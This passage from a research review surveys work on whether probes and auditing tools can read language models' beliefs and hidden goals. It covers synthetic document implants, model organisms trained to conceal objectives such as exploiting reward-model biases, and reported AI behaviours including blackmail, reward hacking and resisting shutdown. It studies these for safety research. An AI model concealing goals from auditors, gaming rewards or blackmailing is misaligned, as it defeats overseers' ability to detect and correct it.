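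The angle between two probes can exaggerate how much they differ, though. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out that activations in their data vary mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can point in quite different directions in the full space and still rank real statements in almost the same order. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it, the similarity of two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one did on the other's data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

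Ying and colleagues also found more transfer when they tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all five kinds and on examples of this behavior did well on everything. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions that range from general to specific, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them.

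The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on labelled examples from every area in which they tested it. Azizian and colleagues also tried training on every task except the one they were testing, and scores dropped substantially. Someone studying a model's beliefs about itself usually lacks dependable labels for those beliefs too. More varied training data may help. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized well.

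Rarity in pretraining text cannot explain all of these failures. Probes for four of the five kinds of truth reached 0.74 on the flattering answers in the pretrained version of the same Llama model, but only 0.62 after post-training. The pretraining text was the same in both cases, but post-training had moved the model's representation of flattery away from that of ordinary factual truth.

How well a probe works also depends on how much working-out a statement requires. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on sentences about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model knew the same facts about cities in both cases. For the same reason, it might be hard to read something that a model has to work out about itself from several clues, even if each clue appears often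 in text.

Putting a question before each statement can sometimes help a probe work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?", probes trained on sums with two operations carried over to facts about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Without the question, they carried over poorly. But the question also changed the truth direction for simple facts, leaving it almost at right angles to the direction found without the question, so an observer would have to train and use the probe with the same kind of prompt.

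### Statements such as "I was trained to do X"

A sentence such as "I was trained to flatter users" uses common words in a common order, so the decline that Haller and colleagues found with typos and Yoda's word order gives little reason to expect a similar decline here. But the content may be unfamiliar, because it links this particular model to this kind of training.

None of the datasets used by Haller and colleagues or in P-StaT contains such statements. The sentences about Norminsk have the right combination of plain wording and unknown content, but there is no fact about Norminsk for a model to believe. The obscure concepts among the retracted statements are real, but nobody counted how often they appear in text, and none of them concerns the model. The argument from rarity depends on evidence about unfamiliar content, which is much weaker than the evidence about unfamiliar wording.

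In plain text, the "I" in the sentence could refer to someone other than the model, such as a salesman. It refers to the model more clearly when the sentence appears as the model's own reply in a conversation, but truth probes are usually trained on plain text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements worked nearly as well when the same kind of statement appeared in a chat format. All its scores shifted by a similar amount, so an observer could still compare statements within a conversation but should not carry over a fixed cut-off for "true".

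The same work cautions that truth probes may respond to whether a statement is coherent or likely, a particular danger with statements about a model's training. "I was trained to be helpful" is a likely thing for any AI assistant to say. A high score for it could come entirely from the large amount of text about assistants, rather than from anything this model has learned about itself. Marks and Tegmark could rule out likelihood as an explanation because their negated sentences were often likely and false. A similar test here would need a model whose real training was unusual, so that the likely statement is false and the unlikely one is true. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Telling FIBS*, where they tested probes on models' denials of hidden goals.

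An ordinary truth probe also places every statement somewhere between true and false, even when the model has no belief about it. The probe in P-StaT has separate directions for true, false and neither, so it can distinguish the sentences about Norminsk from false ones. Such a probe would suit questions about a model's training, because the model may have nothing stored about some of them. With a two-way probe, an observer could easily mistake this lack of information for a belief that the statement is false.

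## Training experiments that add or leave out the relevant statements

Changing the training text is a stronger test than counting what it already contains. Some researchers have added text about AI systems or about a chosen claim. Others have trained models to behave in a certain way without describing that behaviour in the training text. Most measured only what the model wrote, but a few also examined its activations.

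### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that turn against people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model behave badly. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI with a list of blocked terms, which removed about 9% of the data. The other two each received ordinary text plus a different set of machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AI systems facing high-stakes choices took misaligned actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. In the other, they considered such actions but chose the aligned alternative.

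The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had written documents about similar scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

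| Training text | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even on questions that no document covered, while documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not extend to those questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the six-point rise from the documents about misaligned AI is weaker evidence than the 36-point fall from those about aligned AI.

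All four models then went through the same post-training on conversations and preferences. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AI scored 9%, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The harm from the misaligned documents did not last, and after post-training the model trained on them scored better than the one trained on ordinary text. The timing of the aligned documents made little difference. The score after post-training was 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, and 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

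The effect may not extend to more realistic situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The aligned documents still led to better scores than the misaligned ones on the multiple-choice questions, but by a smaller margin. Neither set had a consistent advantage in realistic chats or in tasks where the model used software tools.

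Both studies measured behaviour and did not test whether an observer could read a belief. The multiple-choice questions come close to eliciting one, because a pretrained model that answers as "an AI assistant" is predicting what such an assistant would do. But the documents changed the model's disposition as well as the number of statements about it. Adding passages about well-behaved AI made the model behave better, whereas adding passages about Paris does not change which city is the capital of France. If a probe worked best on the model trained on the passages about AI, an observer could not tell whether the passages had made a belief easier to read or had strengthened the disposition it describes.

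### How synthetic document finetuning works

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by adding a claim about something outside the model. In synthetic document finetuning, they train a model further on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant false claims, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Their procedure had five steps:

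1. The researchers wrote a *universe context*, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then thought up specific documents of each kind.
3. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
4. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.
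5. They trained an existing chat model on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in pretraining.

A typical run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and generating them cost about $80 per claim.

The method also works with claims about the model being trained. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a fictional world designed to make a model put a certain marker in its outputs. The researchers divided this world into 11 key facts, with 75 kinds of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each kind. They turned each of the resulting 33,000 ideas into between one and ten documents.

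### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

A model could learn to repeat "450 °F" without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured *belief depth*, meaning whether the model applies the claim in other contexts, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it internally as it does genuine facts. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit, a method that directly edits the weights associated with a fact.

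To see whether the baking claim spread to other contexts, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. To pressure the model, they told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

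Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claim in their work but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, also kept its implanted claims when it had up to 1,200 tokens to reason about them.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. Either test alone would have misled an observer about how settled the belief was. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted success fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests.

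### Implanted and genuine facts inside the model

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Implants made with synthetic documents usually met this criterion, except for the most implausible claims.

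Persuasive prompts did too, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The ordinary probe therefore cannot distinguish a belief stored in the weights from one the model adopted because of its prompt. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know a model's standing beliefs about itself, since companies' chatbot prompts often describe the chatbot.

A stricter test looked for any direction that could still expose the implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends) and three of the five about earlier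 events.

Such a probe might detect something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a statement seemed. The implanted true claims make it less likely that the probe just detected synthetic text, but it could still have responded to subtler differences in wording.

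Claims about events after the pretraining text was written were probably the hardest to detect, because no earlier text contradicted them and most were already plausible. A model's post-training also happens after that text was written, so documents could perhaps implant beliefs about it equally well. A probe might then fail to distinguish false beliefs about the model's training from true ones.

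### Consistent, direct and varied documents

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set. Some contradicted the universe context, others mentioned the claim only vaguely, and many contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had a language model revise the set in different ways and trained a new model on each version. Making the documents agree with the universe context or state the claim more directly strengthened the model's belief considerably. Making them more realistic helped much less. Attributing the claim to real, invented or unnamed experts and institutions made no difference.

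A plausible reason is that the model learns from every token it has to predict. An unfilled name placeholder does not change what the model learns about ovens from a document, but a passing mention of 350 °F trains the model towards the rival answer. If so, a developer who wants a model to know who made it should worry more about other text that names the wrong company than about the style of the documents.

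The researchers also tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the claim in indirectly related tasks. The two collections would have roughly equal co-occurrence counts, although they produced beliefs of different depth.

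Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models usually began to accept a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed the most. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set many times worked almost as well. These results are good evidence that more statements can cause a stronger belief, but they provide little evidence about legibility because the researchers judged the models by their answers.

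### Facts that appear only in the prompt

A model can also learn to treat a new fact as its own knowledge even if no training document stated that fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models on synthetic documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in a labelled field before each document. They then put a fact the model had never seen in the same field and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

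An answer counted as showing belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, did this 9% of the time, because it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On some harder tests, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact. Its beliefs were weaker when a user asked whether it was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed.

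Events after the model's cutoff were an exception. They were among the easiest facts to implant with synthetic documents about a single fact, but when the fact appeared only in the prompt, the model tended to name the prompt as the source. A model may treat a description of its own training the same way, since it has little earlier knowledge to connect it to.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the lens's output. These words were common when the original model processed an answer based on a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, they were as rare for false facts as for true ones.

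This seems to conflict with the probe in *Believe It or Not*, which classified prompted claims as true in a model without special training. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. Both results could also be correct, because a model might represent that a claim is true according to the prompt and, separately, that it is false in reality. In that case, an observer with only one of the two tools would detect only one of these representations.

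Training on a single false claim can also make a model worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether entities such as Hogwarts, or the invented Ondari River, were real. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while those trained to use the labelled field kept most of it. A probe may therefore classify an implanted claim as true partly because the model has become less discriminating in general. However, Slocum and colleagues' probes still separated ordinary true and false statements.

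### When a developer writes documents about its own model

If $80 worth of documents can make a model believe that cakes bake at 450 °F, a developer can afford to train its model on true information about itself. The developer can choose how often the training data includes facts that it knows and is willing to state, such as who trained the model and when. An outside auditor usually can't change the training data and has to rely on whatever the developer included.

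For *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants its assistant to have. For comparison, it also trained models on the same material rewritten as conversations in which a user asks about Claude and the assistant answers. The models trained on documents recalled the material better and invented less. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining accustoms a model to learning facts from documents, while training on conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up about this topic.

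Training on the documents and on stories about admirable AI systems also reduced how often a model used blackmail in a fictional test, from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the documents lasted through later training with rewards. However, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned more thoroughly about a character called Claude than about themselves from the documents. A probe that worked on statements about Claude might therefore fail on the same statements in the first person.

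Training a model on documents about a tendency can also change that tendency. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits loopholes to earn rewards but never showed it doing so. The documents made the behaviour more or less common, depending on what they described. A developer who only wants to inform a model about its faults may therefore make them worse.

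Later training can make a previously true document false. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. In new cases where the policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

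When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and favoured following rules over making a profit about as often as before. In a related experiment, a model trained with rewards sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

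A probe might detect this false belief accurately, but it would show an observer only what the model learned from the documents, not how the model assigns crews.

The influence of documents can also fade with further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, though the document-trained model had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after another 5,000 training examples on unrelated subjects. A developer would therefore have to check a model's beliefs and behaviour again after each stage of training, even if the original documents were accurate.

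### Behaviour that the training text never describes

A model can sometimes describe a tendency that no document has mentioned. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, without any descriptions of it. When asked about itself without being shown any examples, a model trained on risky choices could say that it takes risks.

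In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tasks with open models. In one, the examples favoured gambles over smaller but certain rewards, and the researchers later asked the model, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In another, the examples contained insecure code, and the researchers' questions included whether the model's code was vulnerable. The third was a game in which the model tries to make a user say a secret word without the model saying it first. In one of the questions afterwards, the researchers listed ten words and asked the model which one it wanted the user to say.

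The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. The researchers trained either small additions to every layer or a very simple change to a single layer.

| Behaviour in the examples | Every layer | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Making a user say "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Making a user say "spring" | 68% | 56% |

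The change to a single layer was about as simple as training can make it. If the layer normally multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the trained layer computes

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number and training chooses only the vectors $a$ and $b$. The addition always points along $b$, and the input affects only its size and sign. Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the trained change with one constant vector, which they added to the original model's activations. This gave nearly the same scores, between 53% and 100%.

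These results weaken the argument from rarity. No training text stated the tendency, yet the model could describe it, and a single direction in its activations was enough to produce the description. The lack of explicit statements had evidently not made the tendency too complicated for a linear tool to capture.

An outside observer might still struggle to find that direction, because Bozoukov and colleagues found it by comparing the models before and after training, or by using the training examples. They did not test whether a truth probe trained on ordinary facts would classify "I prefer risk" as true. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were also nearly perpendicular, and a vector for one behaviour rarely made a model claim the other. Knowing how to read one tendency would therefore be little help in reading another.

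It is also unclear whether these descriptions express beliefs. A vector that pushed a model towards the idea of risk would make it choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, even if it had no belief about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that earlier work also found that training a single constant vector was sometimes enough for a model to describe its behaviour. But such a push should affect every character the model plays. Betley and colleagues found that models could learn different policies for different characters and report each one correctly, and could report behaviour that occurred only after a trigger in the prompt. These results are harder to explain unless the model somehow represents which character behaves in which way, and when.

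The experiments also trained one strong and unusual tendency at a time. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine broader tests. The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about capable AI agents in general. Inference from examples may therefore work best when training makes a model clearly different from other assistants.

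Where such questioning works, the training text does not need to contain a true statement about the tendency. This matters most for tendencies the developer has not noticed, because the developer could not have written true documents about them. Betley and colleagues suggest questioning models in this way to discover unwanted biases in their training data.

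## Reading hidden facts and goals that researchers have trained into models

Nobody has dependable labels for what an ordinary model believes about itself, so researchers train a known secret or goal into a model. They usually also train the model to deny having one, then ask people or other AI systems to find out what it is. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*. What they trained the model to do may differ from what it believes, so careful studies also check that the model acts on its secret or goal.

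### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- *Taboo* models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never write it. The word does not appear in their training data, so each model has to infer it from the hints in 300 example conversations.
- *User Gender* models give advice that suits a man, or advice that suits a woman, while denying that they know the user's gender. They also have to infer the secret, in this case from 500 examples.
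- The *Secret Side Constraint* model receives an ordinary question together with a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of characters. It obeys the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it.

On tasks that required the secret, all three kinds of model did about as well as an untrained model given the secret in its prompt. The training had therefore worked, even though no training example for the first two kinds stated the secret.

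The auditor was a smaller language model. It received one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret. It had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

Some tools used only text. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. *User persona sampling* has the model write the user's next message, because it may have learned secrecy only for the assistant's replies. Other tools used the model's activations. The *logit lens* shows which words a middle layer's activations would produce if they came from the last layer, and sparse autoencoders listed the active features.

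When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time at uncovering the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The activation tools also helped with both, but less. Almost nothing worked on Taboo. Training had suppressed the English word so strongly that prefilling rarely revealed it, although asking for the word in another language worked noticeably better.

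The activation tools failed on Taboo for a different reason. A model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it at that moment, and Cywiński and colleagues found the secret in the activations during only some of the replies. When the models answered ordinary questions, and so used their secrets, the tools helped in most of the tests. Asking about a stored belief can therefore make it unreadable, if the question prompts a refusal that does not depend on the belief.

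### A model that answers questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original on a prompt and record some of its activations. They then give the copy a question, such as what the secret word is, preceded by one placeholder token for each recorded activation. Early in the copy's computation, they change its activation $h$ at each placeholder to

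$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the recorded activation. The fraction gives $v$ a length of 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it as long as the activation already there. The copy then answers in ordinary language.

The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it has to identify the instructions a chatbot had received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the recorded passage. None of the training activations came from a model with an implanted secret.

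On the secret-keeping models, the oracle did better than every earlier activation tool. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. It also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret. But about four in five of its Taboo answers were still wrong, and an observer has no good way to tell which ones, because the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers with little basis.

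Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could read facts that a model had learned from many documents. They invented 100 people, gave each six attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then recorded a model's activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of them, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

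The open models themselves could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Stating the facts often in training had made them easy for the models to recall, but not easy for the oracle to read. The oracle may be only part of the problem, because the models' own accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers turned the same questions into yes-or-no form. The models may have learned the facts in a way that worked for only some kinds of question.

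### The audit for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues applied the design to a hidden goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's goal was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a model's answers during post-training. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so their success does not show how much the activations alone revealed.

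Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Before they trained it to conceal its objective, it could explain its habits. When a user asked why it had ended an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries, it replied that reward models prefer answers with film recommendations. It also exploited biases that were described in its training data but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

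After the concealment training, the model almost never revealed the objective, even under prefilling. In the original audit, making the model write the user's messages had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. Neither method worked after the concealment training.

One sparse autoencoder feature was active across several of the model's habits, such as adding a needless decimal point, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active when the model processed the documents about reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the model's hidden objective when they noticed this. They ran no audit of their own and do not know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical text, including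 chemical terms, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might easily have dismissed it.

### Fourteen behaviours and a choice of tools

Comparing tools requires more than one hidden objective. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional assistant, PRISM-4. The other half learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

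The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools again used only text. Success rose to 58% when a second model wrote many varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to complete.

Activation tools raised the agent's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. For models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The tools helped with one model that was sceptical about regulating AI. The agent discovered this scepticism in one of 16 attempts by chatting, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14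 with an activation oracle.

A tool can also reveal relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low score may therefore reflect the agent's reasoning as well as the model's legibility.

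Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned from demonstrations, which only showed it. This is consistent with the argument from rarity, but other differences between the two groups could also explain it. The largest gains on the document-trained models came from having them complete plain text, the format in which they had learned the behaviour. The two groups also saw very different amounts of training data, and the comparison did not control for how strongly they showed their behaviours.

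### Traces left by narrow finetuning

Researchers gave most of these models their hidden facts or goals through *narrow finetuning*, a short period of further training focused on one subject. A goal that arose on its own would probably develop over long and varied training. If narrow finetuning leaves unusually strong traces of its subject, the tools' success on these models may be weak evidence of how well they would find such a goal.

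Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in 33 models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and looked at the first five tokens of each passage. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

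$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

In a model trained on false facts about cakes, one way of translating this difference into words gave "Culinary" as the top result. When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking methods. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying details.

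Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes regardless of the prompt. In their tests, adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an earlier draft of their work, they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated conversations, and activation tools did unrealistically well on Taboo. They trained the final models on ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret. The oracle's 21% comes from the final models, so it is better evidence than a score on the earlier ones would have been.

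### The same behaviour from different training

A stricter test of the objection holds the behaviour constant and changes how the model learned it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 models of about one billion weights each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

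The most realistic method repeated the part of OLMo's post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with some pairs changed to favour the quirk. Activation oracles revealed the quirk in these models only 10.8% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models on the quirky models' replies, a procedure called distillation. The oracles were right 16.3% of the time on the distilled models, against 41.1% on those trained directly. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the distilled models do not inherit.

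These results support the objection, since models that behave alike can differ greatly in legibility because of their training. But they cast doubt on the simple remedy. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons and clearly more accurate in two, and it made little difference in the other four. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another. Learning from documents had no consistent advantage when the strength of the behaviour was matched, which weakens AuditBench's apparent support for the argument from rarity.

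Narrow finetuning can also make a hidden fact harder to read by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that had learned the same false baking facts and showed them equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens produced words related to the false facts more often in the model that answered normally.

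Across 19 of the OLMo models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and on those that had remained better at conversation (0.61). Damage to these abilities may have hidden the quirk, though the correlations don't prove this because the training method could have affected both. It is therefore risky to assume that every model organism is easier to read than a model with a natural goal. Researchers could underestimate some tools by testing them on damaged models and overestimate others by testing them on models with strong traces.

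### Behaviour that nobody trained in

Researchers can train a second model to put activations into words without using implanted secrets or labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely. AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

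In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders on behaviour that nobody had implanted. They collected surprising replies from ordinary models and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

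Each such experiment became a test question. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, first without the tools and then with one of them. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the move was 15 points or less.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the tools were used. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly identified the cause only 0.6% of the time.

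Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with model organisms to what an auditor has to look for. An implanted secret shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as "gold" in the activations of a model that nobody has asked about gold. A natural mistake is often caused by something already visible in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know what effect it has.

The study changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour, so it supports the objection less directly than it may seem to. A goal acquired during ordinary post-training might be stored in a model's weights and could still appear as an out-of-place concept. But the null result is a reason not to assume that a tool that can identify an implanted secret can also explain why a model acted as it did. A fairer comparison would use the same task for both kinds of behaviour, for instance using the tools to predict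 when an implanted quirk and a natural one will appear.

Developers have begun to rely on these tools despite such doubts, partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says the original aim has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable and is already the basis for monitors on Anthropic's deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

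## Reading whether a model thinks it is being tested

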